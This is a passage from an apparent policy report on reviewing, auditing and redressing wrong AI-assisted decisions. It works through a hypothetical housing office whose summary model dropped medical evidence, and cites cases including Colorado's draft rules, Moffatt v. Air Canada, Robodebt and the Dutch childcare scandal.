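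Advocacy groups fear that flexible wording will let organisations avoid the duty. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The phrase "whenever feasible" is open to that criticism, because a firm that never trains a second reviewer can always claim that nobody else was available. Thornhill wants records made at the time showing what the reviewer considered, which would at least expose reviews done in name only.

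The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the August draft required both knowledge and independence but did not mention a separate department. A newcomer from another team may defer to the caseworker's experience, while a skilled colleague who shares the caseworker's manager and targets may be reluctant to create trouble. The housing office puts its appeals officer under the head of legal services to make her more independent. It can test her knowledge by giving her closed cases with known errors and counting how many she finds. If a colleague within the casework team found more, that would be some evidence for SIFMA's argument.

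### Whether the appeal reviewer may use AI

The August draft banned automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. The woman's case shows why. If the appeals officer starts from a new summary by version 4.2, the doctor's letter will probably be missing again, and the officer will confirm the refusal in good faith.

The ban may not cover AI summaries, because an organisation could argue that Colorado's exclusion for tools that only summarise lets the appeal reviewer use one. But the woman was refused because of a summary, so the housing office sets a stricter rule that the appeals officer must read the original documents before seeing any AI output. The officer can look at the summary afterwards to work out what went wrong.

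The draft also seems inconsistent. If the system malfunctioned, the draft allowed the deployer to repair the system and run the decision again as part of the review. This is probably because the repaired system would be making a new decision rather than advising the reviewer. A second run helps an applicant only if the fault was in the software and the repair worked, so someone still needs to read the file.

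### New evidence and the kind of review

An appeal reviewer can check whether the system worked as intended, or consider whether the result was right. Colorado's August draft made her choose the kind of review that could change the outcome, and illustrated the choice with three cases:

- A tenant loses her lease after the system counts rule violations for which an investigation had cleared her. The reviewer must consider her proof, because a second run of the system would still lack it.
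- A tenant with a perfect payment record gets the same result from accurate data. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and examines the system. If nobody can repair it, she must decide the case afresh from the primary evidence.
- A shop's system refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer finds that it worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the limit, so she confirms the refusal and need not look at anything else.

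The third approach is adequate when a fixed limit applies and the score is accurate. It would fail in the housing office. Version 4.2 was designed to shorten long files, and an appeals officer who asked only whether it had worked as designed might dismiss the woman's appeal. The office should at least require the officer to read the file in every appeal against a refusal.

The appeals officer should also reconsider a decision when there is new evidence, even if the caseworker decided correctly on the evidence she had. Suppose an applicant's appeal includes a specialist's letter that the caseworker never saw. The officer can reverse the refusal, but should record that the letter was new. Otherwise the office will count a sound decision as an AI failure and may look for a fault that does not exist.

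### A reasoned answer and a deadline

The applicant needs to know what the appeals officer did with her argument. Under the August draft, the reply had to state the result, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons, and those reasons had to concern the evidence rather than the system's general logic. A reply such as "Your doctor's letter describes a condition that our rule 4 covers, and we have reversed the refusal" would pass, but "We have reviewed your case and confirm our decision" would not.

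The draft gave deployers ten days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it, and SIFMA supported both limits. The GDPR generally allows one month to respond when someone exercises a right under it, and up to two more for complex cases. English homelessness reviews usually take up to eight weeks. These are long waits for someone in a damp flat, so the housing office aims for 30 days and lets the appeals officer take urgent cases first.

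If the office counts only how many answers go out on time, an appeals officer with too many cases can meet the deadline by rushing to confirm refusals, since a confirmation takes less work than a reversal. At an hour and a half each, 40 appeals a month take 60 hours. The head of housing, who is responsible for workload on the accountability map, needs to provide those hours, and more if clearer letters lead more people to appeal.

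Businesses worry about far larger numbers of review requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued before the August draft that each adverse notice brings a right to request review. It warned that if routine decisions triggered notices, firms would have less time for people who had suffered serious harm. SIFMA wants businesses to be able to deny reviews of some high-volume decisions, such as rejected job or credit-card applications, if the notice clearly states the criteria.

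CCIA's argument supports giving small matters a shorter review. SIFMA's exemption is harder to defend, because clear criteria don't show whether the system applied them to the right facts. A job applicant with three years' experience may read that the employer requires twelve months and have nobody to report the mistake to. Even SIFMA's narrow list of basic human needs includes shelter, so the housing office could not easily rely on either argument.

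### Feedback to the incident register

A reversal helps only the applicant who appealed unless the appeals officer records why the first decision was wrong. The August draft required a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, and a written justification for the result. The housing office also records whether the model's output contained the error, whether the caseworker could have seen the error, and which version of the model produced the output.

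Dismissed appeals belong in the analysis too. If ten people in a month complain that nobody read their medical evidence, and the appeals officer dismisses nine of the appeals because those people did not qualify anyway, the one reversal looks like an isolated mistake, but the ten complaints together suggest that the summaries are leaving out medical letters.

### South Korea's approach

South Korea's General Act on Public Administration lets an agency issue a decision through a fully automated system, including AI, if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. An agency may be able to automate charging a fixed fee, but not judging whether damp makes someone's illness worse.

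South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for public services. Operators must plan for human oversight and for explaining results. The Act also states the principle that affected people should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

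The appeal itself comes from general administrative law. A person can usually object to an agency's decision within 30 days, and the agency has 14 days to answer, with a possible extension of ten days. The person does not have to prove that AI influenced the decision. This helps applicants who don't know what software the office used, and it avoids Colorado's argument over material influence. But an ordinary objection procedure has no provisions designed for AI, such as access to the model's output or a rule against using the same tool twice.

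### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The best-known figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require approval before they pay for treatment. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, they decided about 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and refused about 4.1 million, or nearly 8%. Patients and doctors appealed only about 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 81% of those appealed.

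The housing office might copy parts of the procedure. Someone who took no part in the refusal must reconsider it, and that person must be a doctor if the dispute is about medical need. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an independent body without waiting for the patient to ask.

The 81% should not be read as an error rate, because people choose which refusals to appeal and many send documents that the insurer had not seen. For a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, reviewers examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued during one week in 2019. They found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures cover different years, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large to use the appeal rate as an estimate of the error rate.

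KFF's figures do not show how many refusals involved AI. The link to AI comes mainly from lawsuits. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off care in nursing facilities, and that the program was wrong in 90% of cases. They base that number on how often appeals succeeded, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The success rate in such a small, self-selected group can't establish how often the program errs. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge let claims for breach of contract continue, without deciding what part the program played. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, so it differs from a language model that drafts text.

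### Platform disputes in the European Union

AI's role is better documented in disputes about online posts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The user can complain to the platform or take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform must not decide complaints solely by automated means, and the outside body's decision does not bind the platform.

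By early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Outside bodies handled far fewer. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

The higher figure does not prove that outside reviewers are more accurate. Users who go to an outside body are probably more determined and have stronger cases. Some bodies also find for the user by default if the platform does not hand over the disputed post, so some reversals happen without anyone judging the post. Although each user should learn whether automation was involved, these totals do not separate software mistakes from human ones, and most moderation software classifies posts rather than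 generating text.

### The wrong refusals that nobody appeals

In an ordinary month, before the failure of version 4.2, the housing office refuses 400 people, 20 of them wrongly. Forty people appeal, including five of those 20. If the appeals officer judges every case correctly, she reverses five refusals and confirms 35.

Her success rate is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%, while the true error rate is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. The appeal figures therefore overstate how often the office is wrong. They also leave out 15 of the 20 people it wronged, or 180 over a year, because those people never appealed.

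Both errors have the same cause. A quarter of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, compared with about 9% of those the office was right to refuse. If *w* is the share of refusals that are wrong, and *a* and *b* are the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, the share of appeals that should succeed is:

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

With *w* = 0.05, *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 35/380, the success rate is 0.125. The office can observe this rate but not *w*, which is what it wants to know, and a change in the rate could come from any of the three variables. In the next table, the 20 wrong refusals stay fixed and only the letters that the office sends vary.

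| Letters | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Success rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5 | 35 | 12.5% | 15 |
| Clearer about the evidence used | 12 | 36 | 25% | 8 |
| Vaguer and more persuasive | 2 | 14 | 12.5% | 18 |

With clearer letters, the office corrects more than twice as many mistakes, but the success rate of appeals also doubles, and a head of housing might conclude that the caseworkers have become careless. With the persuasive letters, the success rate stays the same and the number of appeals falls from 40 to 16, which would probably please a manager who saw only those figures.

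Mistakes by the appeals officer make the figures even harder to interpret. If she reverses only two of the five wrong refusals appealed to her and upholds every other refusal, 5% of appeals succeed. That matches the true error rate, but 18 wrong refusals remain and three people have been wrongly refused twice.

### Random audits beside appeals

To learn how often it is wrong, the office has to look at refusals that nobody appealed. After the appeal deadline, it can randomly choose 60 of the month's 360 unappealed refusals and have someone new to each case read the file before seeing the original result. At half an hour each, this takes 30 hours a month.

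A single month's audit would find two or three wrong refusals on average, too few to estimate the error rate reliably. After six months the auditors would have read 360 files. If they found 15 wrong refusals, the rate would be about 4.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 6.8%, or between 9 and 24 hidden mistakes a month. The true number would probably be somewhat higher, because even a careful reader misses some errors. Having a second auditor read part of the sample would show how often the auditors disagree.

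The sample has to be random. If the casework manager picks files that look doubtful, she may find more mistakes, but she can't use them to estimate the error rate across all files. The office can still check more files from a risky group, such as those with medical evidence, by drawing a larger random sample from that group and giving each of its files less weight in the overall figure.

Audits can't replace appeals. The appeals officer finds one wrong refusal for every eight files she reads, while the auditors find one for every 24, because applicants know things about their cases that aren't in the files. An appeal also gives the applicant a hearing. Together, the two methods would correct seven or eight of the 20 wrong refusals each month, and the audit would give the office a fair idea of how many are left.

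The comparison can also show who is not using the appeal. Suppose half the wrongly refused people found in the audits needed an interpreter, but only one in ten of those who appealed did. The office would have good reason to translate its letters or telephone applicants who need an interpreter after refusing them. The auditors should also reread some dismissed appeals to check the appeals officer's judgement. They should reread some approvals too, because people who are given a home rarely appeal.

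## Putting wrong decisions right

When an appeal or audit shows that the housing office wrongly refused someone, the flat may already be gone, and the applicant may have spent months in a damp room or paid a higher rent elsewhere. Redress has to address those losses as well as reverse the refusal.

### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | In the housing office |
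|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The decision, from now on | Whatever the person lost in the meantime | The applicant gets medical priority |
| Backdating | Money or waiting time she should already have had | The harm of going without it | Her place in the queue dates from her first application |
| Corrected records | False information that could cause another wrong decision | Decisions that others have already made | The office deletes "no medical evidence" and tells the landlords it shared this with |
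| Compensation | Losses that the office can't undo | The refusal itself, if nobody reverses it | The office pays the extra rent |
| Apology | Doubt about who was right | Any practical loss | A named manager writes what the office got wrong |
| Change to the system | The risk to future applicants | The losses of past ones | Software checks every summary against the intake list |

The office can choose remedies by listing what the person lost and matching each loss to a remedy. The usual aim is to put her where she would have been without the mistake. The office should give back what she lost where it can, because money is a poor substitute for a home, and compensate her for the rest. It should not ask her to give up other claims in return for a reversal, since she was entitled to the right decision anyway.

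Offices easily forget to pass on a corrected record. If the housing office told three other landlords that an applicant had no medical need, any of them could refuse her for the same false reason. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In England and Wales an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, though lawyers sometimes advise against one in case it looks like a confession.

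People who never appealed a wrong decision lost as much as those who did. They may have believed a persuasive letter or been too ill to argue, and neither is a reason to give them less.

### Routes outside the organisation

An applicant who can't get redress from the office can seek it elsewhere. The details vary between countries, but the main routes differ from one another in similar ways.

| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | What it can produce |
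|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | The affected person, usually after complaining to the office | Bad handling that caused an injustice | Usually a recommendation, such as a payment or a fresh decision |
| Regulator | Anyone can complain, but the regulator chooses its cases | A breach of the law it enforces | Orders and fines, rarely money for the person |
| Tribunal | A person with a statutory right to use it | Usually that the decision was wrong in fact or law | Often a new decision in place of the old one |
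| Judicial review | Someone whom a public body's decision affects, often within a short deadline | That the body acted unlawfully, which is more than making a mistake | Usually an order to decide again |
| Claim for damages | The person who suffered the loss | A legal duty, a breach of it, and a loss that the breach caused | Money |
| Group claim | One or more people on behalf of many | The same, with questions common to the group | Money, often through a settlement that a court approves |

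The woman with the damp flat could show an ombudsman that she sent a doctor's letter and that the office decided without considering it. She would not have to prove anything about AI. A claim against the software's supplier would be much harder to prove.

### An airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that an AI's error can be simple to prove when it is visible. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

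In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the misleading answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the airline owed a duty of care, that the answer was misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the answer was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. A screenshot preserved the answer, and an Air Canada employee had already admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading.

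Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

The airline also produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way before taxes and charges. The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

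Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling does not establish that generative AI was involved. Generative AI did contribute to the two court orders that US federal judges withdrew in 2025. In those cases, as in Moffatt's, the people who challenged the error could read the faulty text, but a housing applicant usually sees only the letter and not the summary behind it.

### Proving what the AI changed

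An applicant who claims damages generally has to show that the error more likely than not caused her loss. If a model's omission was one of several influences on the decision, the office can argue that the caseworker would have refused her anyway.

Suppose caseworkers refuse 50 of every 100 comparable applicants when the summary mentions their medical letter, and 80 of every 100 when it does not. The omission accounts for 30 of the 80 refusals. If *r*₁ is the refusal rate with the omission and *r*₀ is the rate without it, the chance that the omission caused a particular refusal is:

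(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 37.5%

On these figures alone, all 80 people would lose their claims, although the omission harmed 30 of them. If the refusal rate without the omission were 30%, the chance that the omission caused any given refusal would be 62.5%. All 80 would then win, including 30 whom the office would have refused anyway. A court would also look at evidence from each case, such as the caseworker's notes, but the office holds both the notes and the figures.

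*Written evidence (RAI0087)*, a submission to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposes a "reverse burden of proof" to help victims of algorithmic discrimination. The organisation would have to prove that it did not cause the harm. This would give organisations a reason to keep good records, but one that could not reconstruct an honest decision might have to compensate someone for harm it did not cause.

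Another option is to choose a claim that does not depend on the link. To get a refusal reversed on appeal, the woman only needs to show that she qualifies for housing. The AI's influence matters mainly if she wants compensation for what happened between the refusal and its reversal.

### Enforcement by Colorado's attorney general alone

Under Colorado's Act, a person who never received the required notice or review can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over it. The Act makes a breach a deceptive trade practice and gives the attorney general sole power to enforce its duties.

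If the attorney general thinks an organisation can fix a breach, the organisation first gets a formal notice and 60 days to fix it. Organisations that knowingly or repeatedly break the Act can lose this chance. The 60-day cure period will no longer be available from 1 January 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many cure periods it offered, so the public can see how often a warning was enough.

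The Act does not define a cure. A landlord might argue that sending a missing notice within the 60 days cured the violation, even if the applicant had lost the flat months earlier. The Act leaves existing claims in place, including those for discrimination, and complying with it is no defence to them. But an applicant whose file the software misread may have no such claim.

| | Private claim | Colorado's attorney general |
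|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to proceed | The person harmed | The attorney general |
| Who pays to investigate | The person, or a lawyer or funder who expects a share | The state |
| Who must link the AI to a personal loss | The person, if she wants damages | Nobody, for a breach such as a missing notice |
| Most likely to miss | Small losses and people who don't know they were harmed | Isolated cases and those that a short-staffed office can't reach |

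Leaving enforcement to the state alone spares organisations many lawsuits over minor errors in notices, and it can protect people who would never sue. But it depends on having enough staff. For the financial year 2026–27, legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work, assuming it needed 0.4 of a full-time post. The Act is in effect for only the second half of that year, but even one full-time post would be a small staff to cover housing, jobs, credit, education and public benefits across a state.

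### Gaps in the United Kingdom

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that gaps between the UK's laws and regulators will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Its witnesses disagreed about whether the main problem is a lack of rights or a lack of money.

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Ellen Lefley of the law-reform charity JUSTICE pointed out that people can complain about AI only if they know someone used it. UK law gives people a right to information about significant decisions that are solely automated, but she saw no equivalent right when a human takes part. The housing office's decisions fall into that gap. Lefley added that judicial review is too slow and expensive to be an adequate remedy by itself. Police and public authorities have used AI extensively, yet she knew of only one case about police facial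 recognition.

William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, thought the office had sufficient powers to intervene. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the commission was short of funds (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over ten years. Computer Weekly reports that limited resources leave much of the regulators' enforcement reactive.

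Stephenson also described checks by HMRC, the UK tax authority, on people it suspected of claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the person had not left permanently. Some had returned across the Irish land border, but the data did not include their return. She gave this as an example of AI in a poorly regulated area, although the fault she described was in the data.

More money would help regulators find such failures sooner, but a refused applicant would still need a right to know that a model had summarised her file. That right would be of limited use if she could neither afford a lawyer nor wait a long time for a regulator.

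### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than generative AI, shows how long redress can take when an automated error affects hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019 the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits.

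Suppose a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. His annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system would flag him for hiding A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. If he could not explain the difference, perhaps because he no longer had old payslips, the government would record a debt.

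*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government kept using income averaging to calculate debts even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method in individual cases and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. People who appealed successfully could get their own debts removed, but the same calculation continued to produce debts for others.

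A first class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds. A public inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. They supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to it, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The new evidence led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026:

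| Part of the second settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the case | A$475 million |
| Administration of the payments | Up to A$60 million |
| Legal costs | Up to A$13.5 million |
| Fixed payment to people who lost money to an unlawful debt | A$1,750 |
| Fixed payment to others who show that the debt caused them some loss | A$1,000 |
| Individual assessment of psychiatric illness | Up to A$50,000 |
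| Individual assessment of distress and similar harm | Usually up to A$20,000 |

Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start individually assessed payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, October 2026 update). Someone whom Robodebt wrongly charged in 2015 could therefore wait 13 years. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

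Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people also had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive any money, though the court later accepted registrations until mid-May. About 125,000 people registered, or 29% of the 433,000, and some of them may not qualify. One objector argued that poor and marginalised people were unlikely to realise they had to register, especially as the first settlement had not required it. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

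Assessing losses one by one is expensive too. The administrator estimated its costs at A$56.9 million, or about A$455 for each person who registered. Fixed payments avoid much of this work and suit people who have no records. Another objector pointed out that many victims could not afford medical help at the time, so they have no evidence of illness now.

Compensation can also reduce people's benefits. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Australian Government promised laws to exclude the payments from tax, income tests and the recovery of other public money. Services Australia still warns recipients to report changes in their savings, because these could affect their benefits.

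### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded the whole benefit back over small paperwork errors. Its risk-scoring algorithm treated foreign and dual nationality as signs of risk, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues note in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

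The Dutch government offered each wronged parent a fixed €30,000, with an individual assessment for those who had lost more. That is many times Robodebt's fixed payment, but the harm was often greater too, since some families had lost their homes or gone deeply into debt. A large fixed sum can bring relief before anyone has calculated the full loss, but it can't settle the worst cases, which take the longest to assess. Paying the parents also didn't correct the use of nationality, which needed a change to the system.

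### How organisations resist

Pi and colleagues examined 43 cases in which people had challenged an AI system or its use. They drew 87 candidates from an incident database, earlier research and news reports, kept those in which someone made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and coded the responses from court papers, official statements and press coverage. They found six kinds of resistance:

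- **Denying responsibility.** Workday argued that its customers, not its software, made the hiring decisions.
- **Denying or minimising harm.** Arkansas officials stressed that some disabled people had gained hours of home care under a new algorithm, while nearly half had lost a substantial share.
- **Restricting challenges.** Arkansas also argued that people had to exhaust its internal procedures before they could go to court.
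- **Defending the algorithm.** The British prime minister called the system that graded A-level exams in 2020 "robust" shortly before the government abandoned it.
- **Withholding information.** Idaho called the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets a trade secret.
- **Conceding a little, or slowly.** Arkansas gave individual claimants exceptions but resisted a wider audit.

The first category includes Air Canada. Pi and colleagues quote the airline as calling its chatbot a separate legal entity, but in the tribunal's decision, that phrase is Rivers's description of what the airline's argument amounted to.

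Challenges succeeded fastest when the harm was obvious, the responsible organisation was easy to identify and a ready alternative existed. Pupils with bad A-level grades got new ones the same year because teachers' assessments were available. In Idaho, claimants could not see the formula, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a promise of a new system in 2017, but the state had not fully introduced it by 2026.

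The sample includes only disputes that reached the press, the courts or a public database, so it can't show how often organisations resist. An office that quietly corrected its mistakes would probably not appear in it. The six categories are still a useful warning to the housing office, because reversing the woman's refusal but declining to look for similar cases would be a small concession like Arkansas's.

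### The housing office's look-back

In an ordinary month, the housing office wrongly refuses 20 people, and 15 of them never appeal. Suppose the random audit finds enough mistakes among March's refusals to justify a full search, which the office completes in September.

Caseworkers new to the cases read all 360 unappealed files. At half an hour each, this takes 180 hours, and if a careful reading catches 80% of wrong refusals, they find 12 of the 15. A second reading of the other 348 files would take 174 hours and probably find two more. Instead, the office sends those households a list of the documents it considered and asks whether anything is missing or wrong. Thirty reply with something specific. The caseworkers reread those files in 15 hours and find the last three wrong refusals. A real office would not know that only three were left, so it should send the lists even if the first search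 seems to have gone well.

The office then contacts the 15 households without waiting for a claim. Some may have moved, so it telephones as well as writing. This is the core of the letter:

> We were wrong to refuse your application in March. You sent evidence that we did not consider. I am sorry. We have reversed the refusal and restored your original place in the queue. You do not need to apply again or prove that we made a mistake. We also want to repay what this has cost you.

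To decide what each household is owed, the office puts all 15 back into the March queue and works out who would have received each flat it has let since then.

| What would have happened | Households | What the office owes, besides reversal and an apology |
|---|---|---|
| They would have a home by now | 5 | The next suitable home, temporary housing if theirs is unsafe, and their losses so far |
| Two were equally placed for one flat | 2 | The next suitable homes, and half the losses each |
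| They would still be waiting | 6 | Their original place in the queue, and any costs of the refusal |
| They would have had a home but have since found another | 2 | Their losses until the move, any lasting extra cost, and the choice to rejoin the queue |

Suppose a family in the first group pays £850 a month in private rent, and the office's flat would have cost £600. If they would have moved in five months ago, they have lost £1,250. The office should keep paying the £250 monthly difference until it houses them, because otherwise it would save money by making them wait.

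The two equally placed households each had a 50% chance of getting the flat. If each had to prove that it would more likely than not have got the flat, both would fail, even though the office certainly deprived one of them of it. If each household's losses equal the first family's, the office pays the full £1,250 by giving each £625.

The office can't fairly evict the families who now live in the flats, since they did nothing wrong. Moving seven households to the front of the queue would also make other people wait longer because of the office's mistake. Leasing extra homes would shift more of the burden to the office. If it can't afford enough of them, it should give the next suitable homes to those with the greatest need, and use the original application dates to decide between people whose need is equal.

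Compensation for distress and illness is harder to calculate than compensation for rent. The office could offer everyone a modest fixed payment for distress without asking for proof, and individually assess anyone whose health got worse. It should accept reasonable estimates of expenses for which nobody would have kept a receipt, and check whether a payment would reduce someone's benefits before sending it. Anyone who disagrees with an offer should be able to have a person outside the look-back reconsider it, and should still be able to go to an ombudsman or court.

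If the office can't find a household, it should keep the household's place in the queue, set the money aside, and try again through relatives, doctors or charities the applicant had allowed it to contact.
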